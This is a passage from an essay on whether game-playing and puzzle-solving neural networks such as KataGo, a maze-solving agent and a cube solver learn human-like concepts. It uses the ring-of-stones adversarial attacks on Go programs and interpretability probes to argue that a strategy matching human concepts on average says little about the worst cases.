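|---|---|
| Practice from positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used rings whose shapes look only slightly different to a human. The defenders had learned to handle the rings they met in training without learning the general rule. The transformer result also counts against explaining the flaw by the passing of information from neighbour to neighbour, as Wu partly does. Rings are rare in self-play, and this remains a plausible cause because it affects both designs.

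Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs easily learn. The channels in layer 26 suggest that the network does respond to rings but evaluates them wrongly. Either way, its concept of a safe group matches the human one in almost all normal play but fails in positions where an opponent can exploit the difference.

### What a partial match is worth

A defender of the argument can still reasonably make the weaker claim that success implies a strategy that overlaps with a human one. This overlap is useful. "The mouse goes to the cheese" is wrong as a general rule, but thinking in terms of cheese led researchers to the network channels that steer the mouse. "KataGo counts liberties" is also wrong, but with one correction, researchers can use it to predict which positions the program will misjudge, including positions nobody had tried. They could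 not have made that prediction if they had dismissed KataGo's play as completely unlike a human's.

Failures outside training are also informative because they show where the overlap ends. The Sokoban network failed on larger boards because its signals faded, and half-finished exchanges explained some of the largest differences between AlphaZero's evaluation and Stockfish's.

The weaker conclusion is still hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance where a program's strategy will stop matching a human one. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019 without publicly exploiting its weakness with rings of stones, until an attacker with a large computing budget found it. Scientific American quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Agreement with human concepts has the same limitation, because a high average is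 weak evidence about positions nobody has checked.

### Separating a shared strategy from a shared result

Two strategies that choose equally good moves in every training position earn the same reward, so researchers can't tell from a solver's score which one it uses. A useful test needs positions where the human strategy and a specific alternative lead to different moves. Researchers can create such positions by moving the cheese away from the corner of a maze, or by cutting a ring of Go stones while leaving the rest of the board unchanged.

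On the cube, a researcher could collect positions that have a finished corner block but where keeping the block makes the solution several moves longer. A solver that builds on blocks should leave it intact, or restore it within a few moves, even though this takes more moves overall. A solver guided only by distance to the solved state should break it up. Equal success on these positions and on ones where keeping the block adds no moves would not show which strategy a solver uses.

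The same reasoning applies inside the network, where probes alone can't show which strategy it uses. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built an extreme example with a simulated pole on a cart. They kept the system's record of the current state exact but added noise to its predictions of the next one. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the system performed worse. An intervention should therefore change the concept and test for the specific move the human strategy would then require, as the edits to channel 55 did for the mouse's destination.

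Mistakes are especially good evidence, because many methods can find the right move but few produce the same unusual error. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker only against KataGo, but it also used rings to win 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs far stronger than any amateur who can beat the attacker. This suggests that the three programs judge the safety of groups similarly, and that people, who rarely make this mistake, judge it differently.
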